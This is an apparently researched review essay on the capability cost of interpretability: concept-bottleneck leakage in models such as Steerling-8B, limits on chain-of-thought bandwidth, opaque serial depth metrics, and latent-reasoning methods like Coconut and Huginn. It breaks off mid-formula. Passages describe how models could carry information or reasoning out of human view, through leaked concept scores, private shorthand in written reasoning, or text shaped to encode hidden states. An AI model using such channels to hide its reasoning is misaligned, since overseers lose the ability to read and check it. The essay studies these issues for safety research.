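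Gao, Meng and colleagues point out that a strict bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the concept list doesn't cover. If two species differ only in the shape of their tails and no concept describes tails, no choice of ψ can tell them apart, even with more training data.

A model trained on both losses at once can pass extra information through the bottleneck. For example, it might score "black feathers" at 0.91 for crows and 0.95 for ravens. Both scores mean yes, and the usual concept loss differs by only about 0.04 nats between them. But ψ can treat anything above 0.93 as a raven, so the score carries information about the species beyond whether the bird has black feathers. Researchers call this leakage. It makes measurements understate how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable, because the model recovers accuracy by becoming less readable.

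Koh and colleagues addressed this by training ψ on the correct concept labels instead of φ's scores, so that training never rewards φ for encoding extra information in its scores. But ψ then receives φ's mistakes for the first time when people use the model. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would also remove the fine differences between scores, although a pattern of errors in the rounded scores could still carry information.

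Hybrid models recover some of the lost accuracy by also giving ψ a side channel of unlabelled numbers. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe a hybrid language model, CB-LLM, whose developers used adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel, so that its predictions still depend on the named scores. Concept embedding models replace each score with a vector, which can represent a concept in more detail but also allows more leakage.

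### Steerling-8B

The largest test of this design is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs presented in August 2026. The company has released the model and also offers it through a product called Clarity. Its business is interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that readability reduces capability only slightly.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one from text. A Mistral language model described 44 million short passages with about 500 million tags. The researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, removed incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, and the Mistral model named the remaining clusters. The final list has 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labeled a training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens with these concepts.

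Most of the names seem meaningful. The researchers showed nine people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without the names. People recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names a better fit than names written by other people (3.98 versus 3.50 out of 5). The labels on individual passages are noisier. A language model that checked them rated them 2.94 on average, where 2 means the concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present.

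Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order, where an ordinary model writes one token after another. After its 32 layers, an ordinary model of this kind would pass the final vector h straight to the output step. Steerling-8B has a concept module there, which splits h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each weighted by the concept's score. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that have vectors but no names. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two parts miss. The output step is linear, so the score of every candidate token splits exactly into contributions from these three parts. In its final form, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for any token, few enough to inspect.

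The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the concept loss first combines the scores of individual tokens:

passage score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give a passage score of 0.64, and one token with a score near 1 brings the passage score close to 1. Two other losses train the unknown part to reproduce what the known part leaves out and discourage it from duplicating the known part.

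### How much goes through the names

The remainder makes the module a much weaker constraint than a strict bottleneck. It is defined as ε = h − k̂ − û, so the three parts add up to h. In normal use, the output step therefore receives the same vector as it would without the module. Any pressure on the model comes from training, when the software randomly drops part of the remainder and sometimes replaces the model's concept scores with the correct labels.

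Madsen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters without the remainder. Its loss was well above the ordinary version's throughout training. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%, it scored about 31% instead of 36%, losing nearly half its margin over guessing. The score dropped even though the model could still use its roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts. To save computation, the researchers had confined those concepts to 256 of the vector's 2,304 dimensions, which may explain part of the drop. None of their ablations left a model with only named concepts.

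The company's measure of how much the concepts contribute doesn't isolate the named ones either. For each token it computes

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

The base model averaged 88%, but it would have scored the same if named concepts had contributed 1% and unnamed ones 87%. Using absolute values can also hide cancellation. If named concepts add 5 to a token's score, unnamed concepts subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' combined contribution is 91%, although the net score comes entirely from the remainder. The published figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a prediction depends on concepts that people can read.

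The layers before the module hold about 96% of the parameters and are as opaque as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole network. Their concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. Given the sentence about Dallas, the module might show that the text concerns state capitals, but the step from Dallas to Texas happens in the earlier layers, which have no named concepts.

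Concept names can also stop fitting without the model performing any worse. In another small-scale test, the researchers trained two models. For the first, they replaced the known scores with the correct labels half of the time throughout training, and for the second, they phased out the replacement early. The models were equally capable. A language model then rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens its vector favoured, and the rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 for the first model but stalled near 2.6 for the second. The finished Steerling-8B scored 3.77, but this doesn't rule out leakage, because a vector can favour the right tokens while the concept's score also carries other information.

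If a name is accurate, adding the concept's vector should make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, about a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. They then trained the model to respond to injected concepts, and its average score for expressing them rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Describing the concept in a prompt had scored 0.91 before this extra training. But the prompted text was much more fluent, scoring 1.59 out of 2, compared with 1.06 for the injected text after the extra training.

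### Scores against other models

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average performance of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This holds for the base model, before instruction training:

| Model | Base model, average of seven tests | After instruction training, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
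| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the 57.8 average of the six other base models. It scores higher than the two weakest and trails the best by nearly 16 points. After instruction training, it scores 26% below the average of the five models in the comparison. The gap is widest in mathematics and general knowledge. On a test of harder mathematics, the base model scored 8%, while LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored 31%.

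These comparisons can't show how much the concept module reduces capability, because Guide Labs didn't train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without it. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute than its rivals, which makes the module look more harmful than it is. Its developers also made mistakes unrelated to concepts. They hid too many tokens late in training, which damaged the model's general knowledge until a further training stage repaired it, and they included too little mathematics and code. The rival models also differ in data and design.

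### Whether the cost grows with scale

The scaling study is better suited to this question because Madsen and colleagues trained families of both left-to-right and diffusion models with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module "shifts the compute-optimal scaling exponents by a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and that the capability lost to interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

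They list compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ operations for models without concepts and from 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for models with them. The two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten, so the comparison covers much less than their stated three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the study, and has no counterpart without concepts.

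One of the exponents describes how the best model size grows with compute. It rose from 0.53 to 0.62 when the researchers added concepts to the left-to-right models, so a developer with more compute should put more of the increase into parameters. The exponents don't measure how much capability the models lose when concepts are added.

Another exponent describes how fast the loss falls:

lowest loss = a × C^α

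Here C is compute, and α went from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. The difference in α changes the ratio between the two losses as compute grows, so its effect on loss isn't fixed. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept models' loss by an extra 2.3% in the left-to-right pair and 4.3% in the diffusion pair. The size of the gap also depends on a. The study plots the losses and tabulates the exponents and floors, but gives no figures for the gap between matched models.

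Madsen and colleagues attribute the concept models' steeper slope largely to a handicap of the smallest models. This weakens the exponents' implication, more favorable than the company's summary, that the concept models would catch up with the others and then overtake them. The list of concepts has the same length at every size, so the concept module makes up a larger share of a small model. In a network whose layers have about 9 million parameters, the module adds another 74 million, or 89% of the total. At 8 billion parameters its share is 4%, and it would be below 1% in a frontier model. The gap between the curves therefore narrows as this overhead shrinks, regardless of whether the performance lost by using readable concepts changes with size.

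The fitted floors are another reason for caution. The left-to-right models have a floor of 1.86 nats without concepts and 1.19 with them. If these estimates were right, models with concepts would eventually predict text much better than any ordinary model could. More likely, the range is too narrow for the fits to locate the floor. The 90% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59.

The formula without a floor, which supplies the values of α, also predicted Steerling-8B's loss poorly. It gave about 2.25 nats, but the model's actual loss was 2.72. A formula with a floor came closer, at 2.61. The remaining 0.11 nats is the error in forecasting one concept model's loss from smaller concept models, so it doesn't measure how much loss the concepts add.

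The study supports the narrower conclusion that a large, labelled concept module next to the output doesn't hurt performance more as the network grows, at least in the range tested. But all of these models kept the remainder, so the result provides little evidence about a model that has to predict through named concepts alone. Even if the gap stayed constant in nats, closing it would take a growing multiple of compute as the reducible loss fell.

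### Borrowing names from a text model

A vision-language study from May 2026 used a different way to get names. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with models that answer questions about pictures. An image network turns each patch of a picture into a vector, a small trainable map called a projector converts it into the language model's format, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on these language models and used AI to label the features. Kravets and colleagues trained the projector with an added penalty:

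total loss = prediction loss + |SAE(e) − e|²

Here e is the representation of an image patch inside the language model, and SAE(e) is its reconstruction from the text features. The penalty applies to the first five layers and pushes these representations towards ones that the labelled features describe well. It constrains only training. The finished model runs without the autoencoder, so it can still use whatever the features miss. Training updates only the projector and leaves the weights of the image network and the language model unchanged.

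For one combination of models, the most active features matched something visible in the picture about three times as often, on average, with the penalty as without it. The names also predicted the effects of edits. When the researchers subtracted an object's feature from the patches showing it, or added another object's feature, the description often changed accordingly, for example from a cat on a couch to a dog on a couch. On a scale from 0 to 2, replacing one object with another scored 1.46 with the penalty and 0.06 without it. Editing worked well only with DINOv2, an image network whose output preserves where things are.

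The effect on capability depended on the language model. The table shows accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about pictures, without and with the penalty:

| Language model | CLIP images | I-JEPA images | DINOv2 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 43.0% → 41.0% | 40.5% → 39.2% | 43.5% → 42.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.6% → 44.2% | 44.9% → 42.4% | 47.4% → 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% → 44.5% | 39.6% → 44.5% | 41.0% → 51.6% |

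With the penalty, every Gemma model scored worse and every Llama model scored better. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the larger Gemma lost more than the smaller one with two of the three image networks. The Llama models may have had more to gain, because without the penalty, image patches never came to resemble text inside Llama, and its scores were below those of the much smaller Gemma. The projector also learned from only about 1.3 million examples, and a restriction is most likely to help when data are limited. The study shows that features with readable labels can guide training towards a better solution, but it doesn't test whether a language model could learn as much if it had to compute with those features from the start.

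### Whether human concepts cap capability

Even if named concepts cost little today, there is an argument that they must hold back a sufficiently capable model:

1. The best model of the world uses some concepts that people lack.
2. A model confined to human concepts has to do without them.
3. More capable models depend more on such concepts, so the cost grows with ability.

Chess provides good evidence that a machine can have useful concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for concepts that were missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind.

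This supports the claim that people lack some useful concepts, but it also shows that they can learn at least some of them. A list of human concepts could therefore grow as machines discover more. The experiment is weak evidence of how far the list could grow, because Schut and colleagues selected learnable concepts and taught them to some of the world's best players. With four players and no comparison group, practice could explain part of the improvement. The grandmasters also learned from examples, so their better moves don't show that they could write the description a concept layer needs.

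Models may also use fewer alien concepts than the argument assumes. On one view, different learners converge on the same abstractions because there are only so many useful ways to summarise the world. A person or a neural network predicting what a forest will look like next year does better by tracking trees than by tracking arbitrary volumes of wood and air.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Kravets and colleagues found that, without any penalty, image patches came to resemble text features in the later layers of Gemma but not in Llama. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that models with the same accuracy can work very differently inside. Even if machines do converge, they may not converge on human concepts. Several superhuman chess programs could all arrive at a concept that no person has. Convergence is therefore more reassuring for everyday objects than for fields where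 machines have gone well beyond human knowledge.

A strict bottleneck with a fixed list of human concepts discards any concept not on the list, but a model may be able to express a new concept by combining old ones. There are about 10¹⁰⁹ ways to choose 32 concepts from Steerling-8B's list. A model could in principle identify an unfamiliar chess pattern by a long combination of familiar ones, but long combinations take more computation and are harder for a person to follow. Steerling-8B's module only adds concepts together, so the model's opaque layers have to work out any interaction between them beforehand. An unknown channel avoids the loss of information, but people can't read what passes through it.

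A more optimistic reply is that a constraint lowers performance only when it keeps training from finding the structure that predicts best. Ordinary training is powerful because it can search a huge range of internal structures, but nothing steers it towards one that people find simple. Weak pressure towards readability changes little, while strong pressure in the wrong direction severely reduces performance. But if developers knew part of the world's real structure and built it in, training would have less to search for, and the model could become both more readable and more capable. The gains with Llama fit this account.

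However, developers would need to know the right structure in advance. Guide Labs' list contains concepts that a mid-sized language model identified in web pages, papers and code. It is a good inventory of topics people write about, but it was never meant to be a theory of how the world works. With enough data, an unconstrained model may also learn the same structure, along with any the developers missed.

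The capability loss would grow as models improve only if unnamed concepts accounted for an increasing share of what capable models get right. That share could grow more in protein design, where a model only needs to produce proteins that work, than in contract drafting, where lawyers have to recognise its reasoning. People may also learn new concepts quickly enough to keep the list useful in some fields but not in others. No experiment has measured this share across a range of model sizes. The test without a remainder came closest, but it used only one size. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder in Steerling-8B partly because they didn't know how the loss from removing it would compound at larger scale.

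## How much written reasoning can carry

An ordinary reasoning model has no concept layer, and its neurons and weights are as hard to interpret as those of any dense network. People can read only the tokens it writes between the question and the answer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) attribute the readability of these tokens to the model's initial training on text that people wrote, because the best way to predict that text is to use words roughly as people do. The model's hidden states never had to imitate human writing, so they have no such tie to human meanings.

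Having to reason through text is a readability constraint that ordinary transformers already have. How much capability they lose to it depends on how much information has to go through the text.

### Bits per token and bits per hidden state

A token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary of V tokens, so it can carry at most log₂ V bits. That is 15 bits for a vocabulary of about 32,000, 17.6 for gpt-oss-120b and 18 for Google's Gemma 3 models. A hidden state has far more room. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, compare a 15-bit token with a state of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits:

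2,560 × 16 = 40,960 bits

40,960 / 15 ≈ 2,700

Real text carries far less than 15 bits per token because much of it is predictable, as Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. The Chinchilla estimate of the lowest possible loss is 1.69 nats, or 2.4 bits, per token. If written reasoning were about as predictable as ordinary text, the gap would be 17,000-fold.

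However, a hidden state also holds much less than it has room for. The figure of 40,960 bits assumes that all 2,560 numbers vary independently and that later layers can distinguish all 65,536 values of each. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula for one state:

capacity = d_eff × log₂ B

Here d_eff is how many of the hidden state's numbers can usefully vary, and B is how many values the model can distinguish for each. Eighteen numbers with two distinguishable values each would match a Gemma 3 token, so a hidden state can easily hold more than a token. But the multiple could be far below 2,700. In the earlier example, a state with 10,000 numbers contains 100 of a million stored features. Specifying which 100 takes about 1,470 bits, which is as much as 100 tokens can carry but less than 1% of the 160,000 bits the state has room for.

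A model also has to learn to use the extra capacity that hidden states provide. Chen and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on school mathematics problems with hidden states in place of written steps, and rewarded it only for the final answer. It did no better than a version that answered immediately, and much worse than a version trained on written steps. The training signal was strongest at the first hidden state and faded at the later ones, so training did little to improve those. Hidden states became useful when the researchers guided the training with written solutions.

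A narrow channel can even help. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, point out that choosing a token removes any error too small to change the choice. If a model passes on its hidden state instead, small errors carry over to the next step. Suppose each step adds an expected squared error of e and multiplies the existing error by L. After M steps, the expected squared error is

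e × (1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2M−2))

With L = 1.1, the error reaches about 66,000 times e after 50 steps. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3 times e, so the problem is serious only if the network amplifies errors. Tokens don't remove every error, because a wrong token stays in the text and attention can still draw on the slightly wrong hidden states behind earlier tokens.

### The two directions of information flow

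The ratio of 2,700 is an imperfect guide to the loss of capability because each step can use attention to draw on the hidden states at earlier positions, as well as on the last token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes information as moving freely from earlier positions to later ones, but only upwards through the layers. At later positions, layers 21 and above can use what layer 20 computed, but layers 1 to 20 can receive it only through the chosen token, which is fed back in at the bottom of the network.

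Suppose a 36-layer model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it works out at layer 20 that the state is Texas. If its later layers can recall the capital of Texas, it can answer "Austin" without writing anything down first. If only layer 10 can recall it, the information arrives too late. But the model can write "Texas", which makes the word available to layer 10 at the next position. The model needs to pass only that one word back to its early layers, rather than its full hidden state.

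The text therefore needs to contain only what the lower layers must process again. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that hidden states can show whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant reasoning. Models can then stop writing early with little or no loss of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues removed the bottleneck by feeding the whole top-layer state back into the model along with each token. The resulting models matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, a far smaller gain than one would expect from the ratio of bits.

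### Paying in length

In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simplified model of a transformer, limiting the flow of information between positions inside the network doesn't make any problems impossible to solve, provided the transformer can write enough. They suspect that this flow is much narrower in practice than the network's size suggests.

In their model, wherever the text so far is split in two, the network can produce the next token using only the later part, an *a*-bit summary of the earlier part, and *b* tokens looked up from the earlier part. These limits stay the same however long the text gets. Such a network can't tell in one step whether a long string has more ones than zeros, because a running count needs more bits as the string grows.

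If the network can write intermediate steps, a summary of 2 bits and 3 looked-up tokens are enough to solve any decidable problem, which is a yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly in finite time. In the proof, the network imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes one symbol at a time on a tape, by writing out the tape and the machine's state after every step. Each new symbol depends on only a few earlier ones, so the network can compute it from the summary and the looked-up tokens.

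Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, worked out how much text this takes. The original model put no limit on the computation behind the summary, so a network could solve any problem, even an undecidable one, by copying out its input. They first required the network to compute the summary under the same limits as everything else, and the result about decidable problems still held. They also stopped the vocabulary from growing faster than the problem's set of symbols, so that a network couldn't pack ever more information into each token.

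For the problem of comparing ones and zeros, the amount of text depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Tokens grow as | For 1,000 digits, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a Turing machine with one read-write head | n³ | 1 billion |
| Imitating one with two heads | n² | 1 million |
| Keeping a written count | n log n | 10,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | n | 1,000 |

Two other problems also need written reasoning that grows at least in proportion to the input. One is finding two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of a chosen number. The other is finding out whether a path connects two points in a network. Some problems need less, such as following a chain of 10 references through a list, which takes only about 10 written steps however long the list is.

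Tomlinson and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the three harder problems, with inputs of up to about 100 items. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input. When the researchers had it reason in its visible answer in at most 50 or 100 words, it did worse on long lists and large networks. With 200 words, it solved nearly all of those problems.

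These results fit the theory, but they come from three artificial tasks, and the lower bounds apply to real models only if information flows between positions as narrowly as the theory assumes. A short written method also helps only if the model uses it. When told to write out its count of the ones in its visible answer, GPT-5.2 often refused or jumped to a wrong total. Still, the theory suggests that models compensate for a narrow channel mainly by writing more. Because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, the computation grows faster than the length of the text.

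### Opaque serial depth

How much a model has to write also depends on how much it can compute between tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this by opaque serial depth, the longest run of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through something readable. They treat the whole process, including every token the model feeds back to itself, as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. They mark the readable points, such as the written tokens, and find the longest path that doesn't pass through one.

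Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of a reasonable size. Without the size limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit within the size limit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

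- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which gives a depth of 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time, adds the products in two rounds of pairs and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them in the same way, which gives 1 + 2 = 3.

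The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening each hidden layer from 4 neurons to 4,096 would raise the depth only to 29, because the extra work happens in parallel.

For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the same method gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations in a row for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens. This is far more than the number of steps a person would recognise as reasoning, since just adding up the 5,376 numbers in one hidden state takes 13 of these operations.

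If some widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that ordinary programs can solve efficiently, including some planning problems. This is a reason to expect that models have to write down parts of long plans. But the conjectures are about how circuit depth must grow with problem size, so we can't use them to tell which plans are too long for a model like Gemma.

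### Loops and hidden states fed back

The depth of an ordinary transformer hardly changes when it writes more, because each token starts a new count. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of runs. If a model feeds back hidden states instead of tokens, the count never restarts while it reasons. For hypothetical versions of Gemma 3 27B, the bounds would be roughly:

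| Design | Longest unreadable run | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | One pass through the network | 11,662 |
| All layers run four times per token | Four passes | 47,000 |
| 1,000 hidden states fed back | 1,000 passes | 12 million |

Wang and colleagues' design also has a very high opaque depth, even though it writes ordinary text, because the hidden states form an unbroken path alongside the tokens. They point out that their change doesn't lengthen the total computation, since a thousand tokens take a thousand passes with or without it. But it lets information return to the bottom of the network through hidden states as well as through readable tokens, which are the only route in an ordinary transformer.

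*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with some looped models. If the first run at a new token can use what the last run computed at earlier tokens, information gets back to the start of the loop without becoming text. Opaque depth then grows with the length of the text, even if the model runs its layers only a few times per token.

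Making ordinary transformers larger adds depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety group Redwood Research, find that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the parameters they use per token. If training compute grows fivefold a year and parameters used per token grow as the square root of compute, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 22%, a year. At that rate, depth would take three to four years to double, whereas running every layer twice per token would double it immediately.

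Absolute depth figures depend on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, the DeepMind researchers get 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automated calculator. The Redwood group gets 1,954, partly because it counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation. The group therefore recommends that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, calculated the same way.

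Depth can also be high for harmless reasons. In the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly rescaling 16 numbers adds about 12,200 to the depth. The rescaling has no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues see no way for it to hide dangerous reasoning, and they regard this result as a flaw in their measure.

### What counts as a readable step

Any figure for opaque depth depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. An evaluator can test whether people or other models can use the information at a point to answer questions about the computation, or can look at how developers trained the model. A point is more likely to be readable if training pushed it towards human text and applied little pressure in other directions.

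The Redwood group wanted a rule that a developer could apply before training a model. A step counts as readable under its rule if it meets three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. The outputs contain only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few with clear functions, such as marking the end of a text.
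3. Nobody has modified the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

This rule is stricter than DeepMind's about mixtures of tokens. Some models feed back a weighted average of several possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still count this as readable, because the mixture consists of known tokens and other researchers found that only a few of the possible paths matter in practice. The Redwood group doesn't, because the model wasn't trained on such averages when it learned language. The group also excludes new tokens that a model learns to use without any link to human words. Such tokens can carry as few bits as ordinary ones, so limiting the number of bits doesn't guarantee that people can read the reasoning.

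The third condition rules out hidden reasoning disguised as text. A developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn each hidden state into text and back before the next step. The model would appear to reason in words, but training would have shaped those words to reconstruct hidden states, regardless of what the words mean to a person.

The Redwood rule is much more permissive about how ordinary written reasoning changes later in training. It treats every token as readable, even if the model has learned to solve problems in text that people can no longer follow. If a model writes 10,000 tokens in a private shorthand, the unreadable run is 10,000 passes long, but the rule counts it as one.

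Sheffield and colleagues deliberately accept this failure because nobody can know before training whether the text will stay legible. They also worry that requiring legibility would encourage developers to train models to write clean English that no longer reflects the models' reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat strong training for correct answers as a reason to doubt that the text is still readable. They suggest replacing the text with a paraphrase and checking whether the model still performs as well. If performance falls, the model may have relied on something in the text that people can't see, although unfamiliar wording alone can also cause a drop.

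## What models gain by reasoning outside text

If reasoning in text reduces a model's capability, the model should regain some of it when a developer lets it reason in hidden states. This usually changes two things at once. The model may do more computation before it writes each token, and it may carry more information from one step to the next. Experiments must separate these changes to measure how much capability the text constraint removes. Developers can also give an ordinary transformer more computation, by adding layers or letting it write more, so only the gain from carrying more information shows what a model loses by having to put its reasoning into words.

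### Coconut and its controls

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", using the small model GPT-2. After reading a question, the model stops choosing tokens for a while. Instead, it uses the vector that its last layer produces at one position directly as the input at the next.

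Training starts with full written solutions. In later stages, hidden states replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on until the model writes only the answer. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the hidden states don't have to record the steps they replace.

The researchers tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they wrote. Each ProsQA puzzle lists rules about made-up categories, and the model has to find the chain of rules that leads to the right answer. Some control models had the same staged training but received "pause" tokens in place of hidden states. Pause tokens give a model extra positions to compute in without passing its last hidden state back to the first layer.

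| Training method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut's lead of almost 20 points over written reasoning on ProsQA attracted the most attention, but nearly all of that lead comes from the staged training. A model that went through the same stages, with neither hidden states nor pauses replacing the written steps, scored 95.5%. ProsQA therefore provides almost no evidence that reasoning in text limited the model's accuracy.

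On GSM8K, using hidden states instead of pause tokens raised accuracy by 10 points. This gain doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of the wider channel, because Coconut also does more sequential computation. A model can process all its pause tokens at once, but it must compute hidden states one after another. Written reasoning is also sequential, and it beat Coconut by almost 9 points despite its narrower channel. It used about 25 tokens per problem, while Coconut used six hidden states and a short answer, so Coconut achieved more per step but was less accurate overall.

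Hao and colleagues proposed that a hidden state can hold several possible next steps at once, so that the model searches many paths in parallel. When they made the model switch to text after one hidden state, it spread its probability over several branches of the puzzle. After two, most of the probability was on one branch. Later work has cast doubt on how much this parallel search matters. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's hidden states has little effect on its answers, and suggests that some of the gains come from shortcuts in the test data. That fits the results of the ProsQA controls.

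Coconut also did badly on a newer model. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, trained Llama 3.2 1B with it and got 23.1% on a version of GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning. They think the early layers cause the problem, because those layers receive only token vectors during training and the last layer's hidden states look very different.

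Their own method feeds back a weighted average of token vectors instead of a raw hidden state. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages scored 79.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, while raw hidden states scored 67.8% and written reasoning 73.8%. The averages also took 3.6 times fewer steps than text. However, the researchers capped reasoning at about 4,000 tokens. Written solutions to the AIME 2024 competition problems averaged 4,016 tokens, so most of them probably hit the cap, and some on MATH-500 may have too. Part of the averages' lead over text may therefore come from fitting within the limit. The cap doesn't explain their 12-point lead over raw hidden states, since both kinds of latent reasoning were short. Because the averages are the more restricted channel, that lead suggests that how much information a channel can carry matters less than whether the model can use it.

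### Recurrent depth

A looped transformer mainly adds computation. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) describes the best-known public example, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn has only eight layers: two prepare the input, four form a core that runs repeatedly, and two turn the result into a prediction. When the core runs 32 times, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

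For each token, the core starts from random numbers and revises them on every run. It also receives the prepared input each time, so that its revisions stay related to the question. During training, the number of runs varied at random, averaging about 32, so that users could later choose how long the model computes. To save memory, the researchers sent the training signal back through only the last eight runs.

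The loop improves Huginn's performance. When the loop ran 32 times and Huginn wrote out its solutions, it solved 42% of GSM8K problems under lenient marking. With one run, it solved none. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that passes through the core only once. After each model had trained on 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 10.2% on GSM8K and its twin scored 2.2%. The relative gap was smaller on science questions that mostly require recall, where Huginn scored 81% and its twin 73%.

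But the twin had the same number of parameters as Huginn, not the same training compute. Huginn's training used roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token, about as much as a 32-billion-parameter transformer would. A fairer comparison is with OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Huginn's training took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations and OLMo 2's about 1.7 × 10²³. OLMo 2 solved 66% of the GSM8K problems. Some of its lead must come from better data and from the fact that Huginn was trained in a single academic run on an untested mixture, but Huginn's loop didn't make up for those disadvantages.

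*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K problems without letting it write out its steps. Running the model's core more times did not bring its accuracy close to what it achieved with written steps. The study found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning within these repeated runs, though it could not rule it out.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, asked what looping is worth when compute is equal. They trained 116 small models in which every token passes through 20 layers. In some, all 20 are different. In others, part of the network is a shorter block that runs two, four or eight times. They then fitted a scaling law in which a model's effective size is

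N_once + r^φ × N_loop

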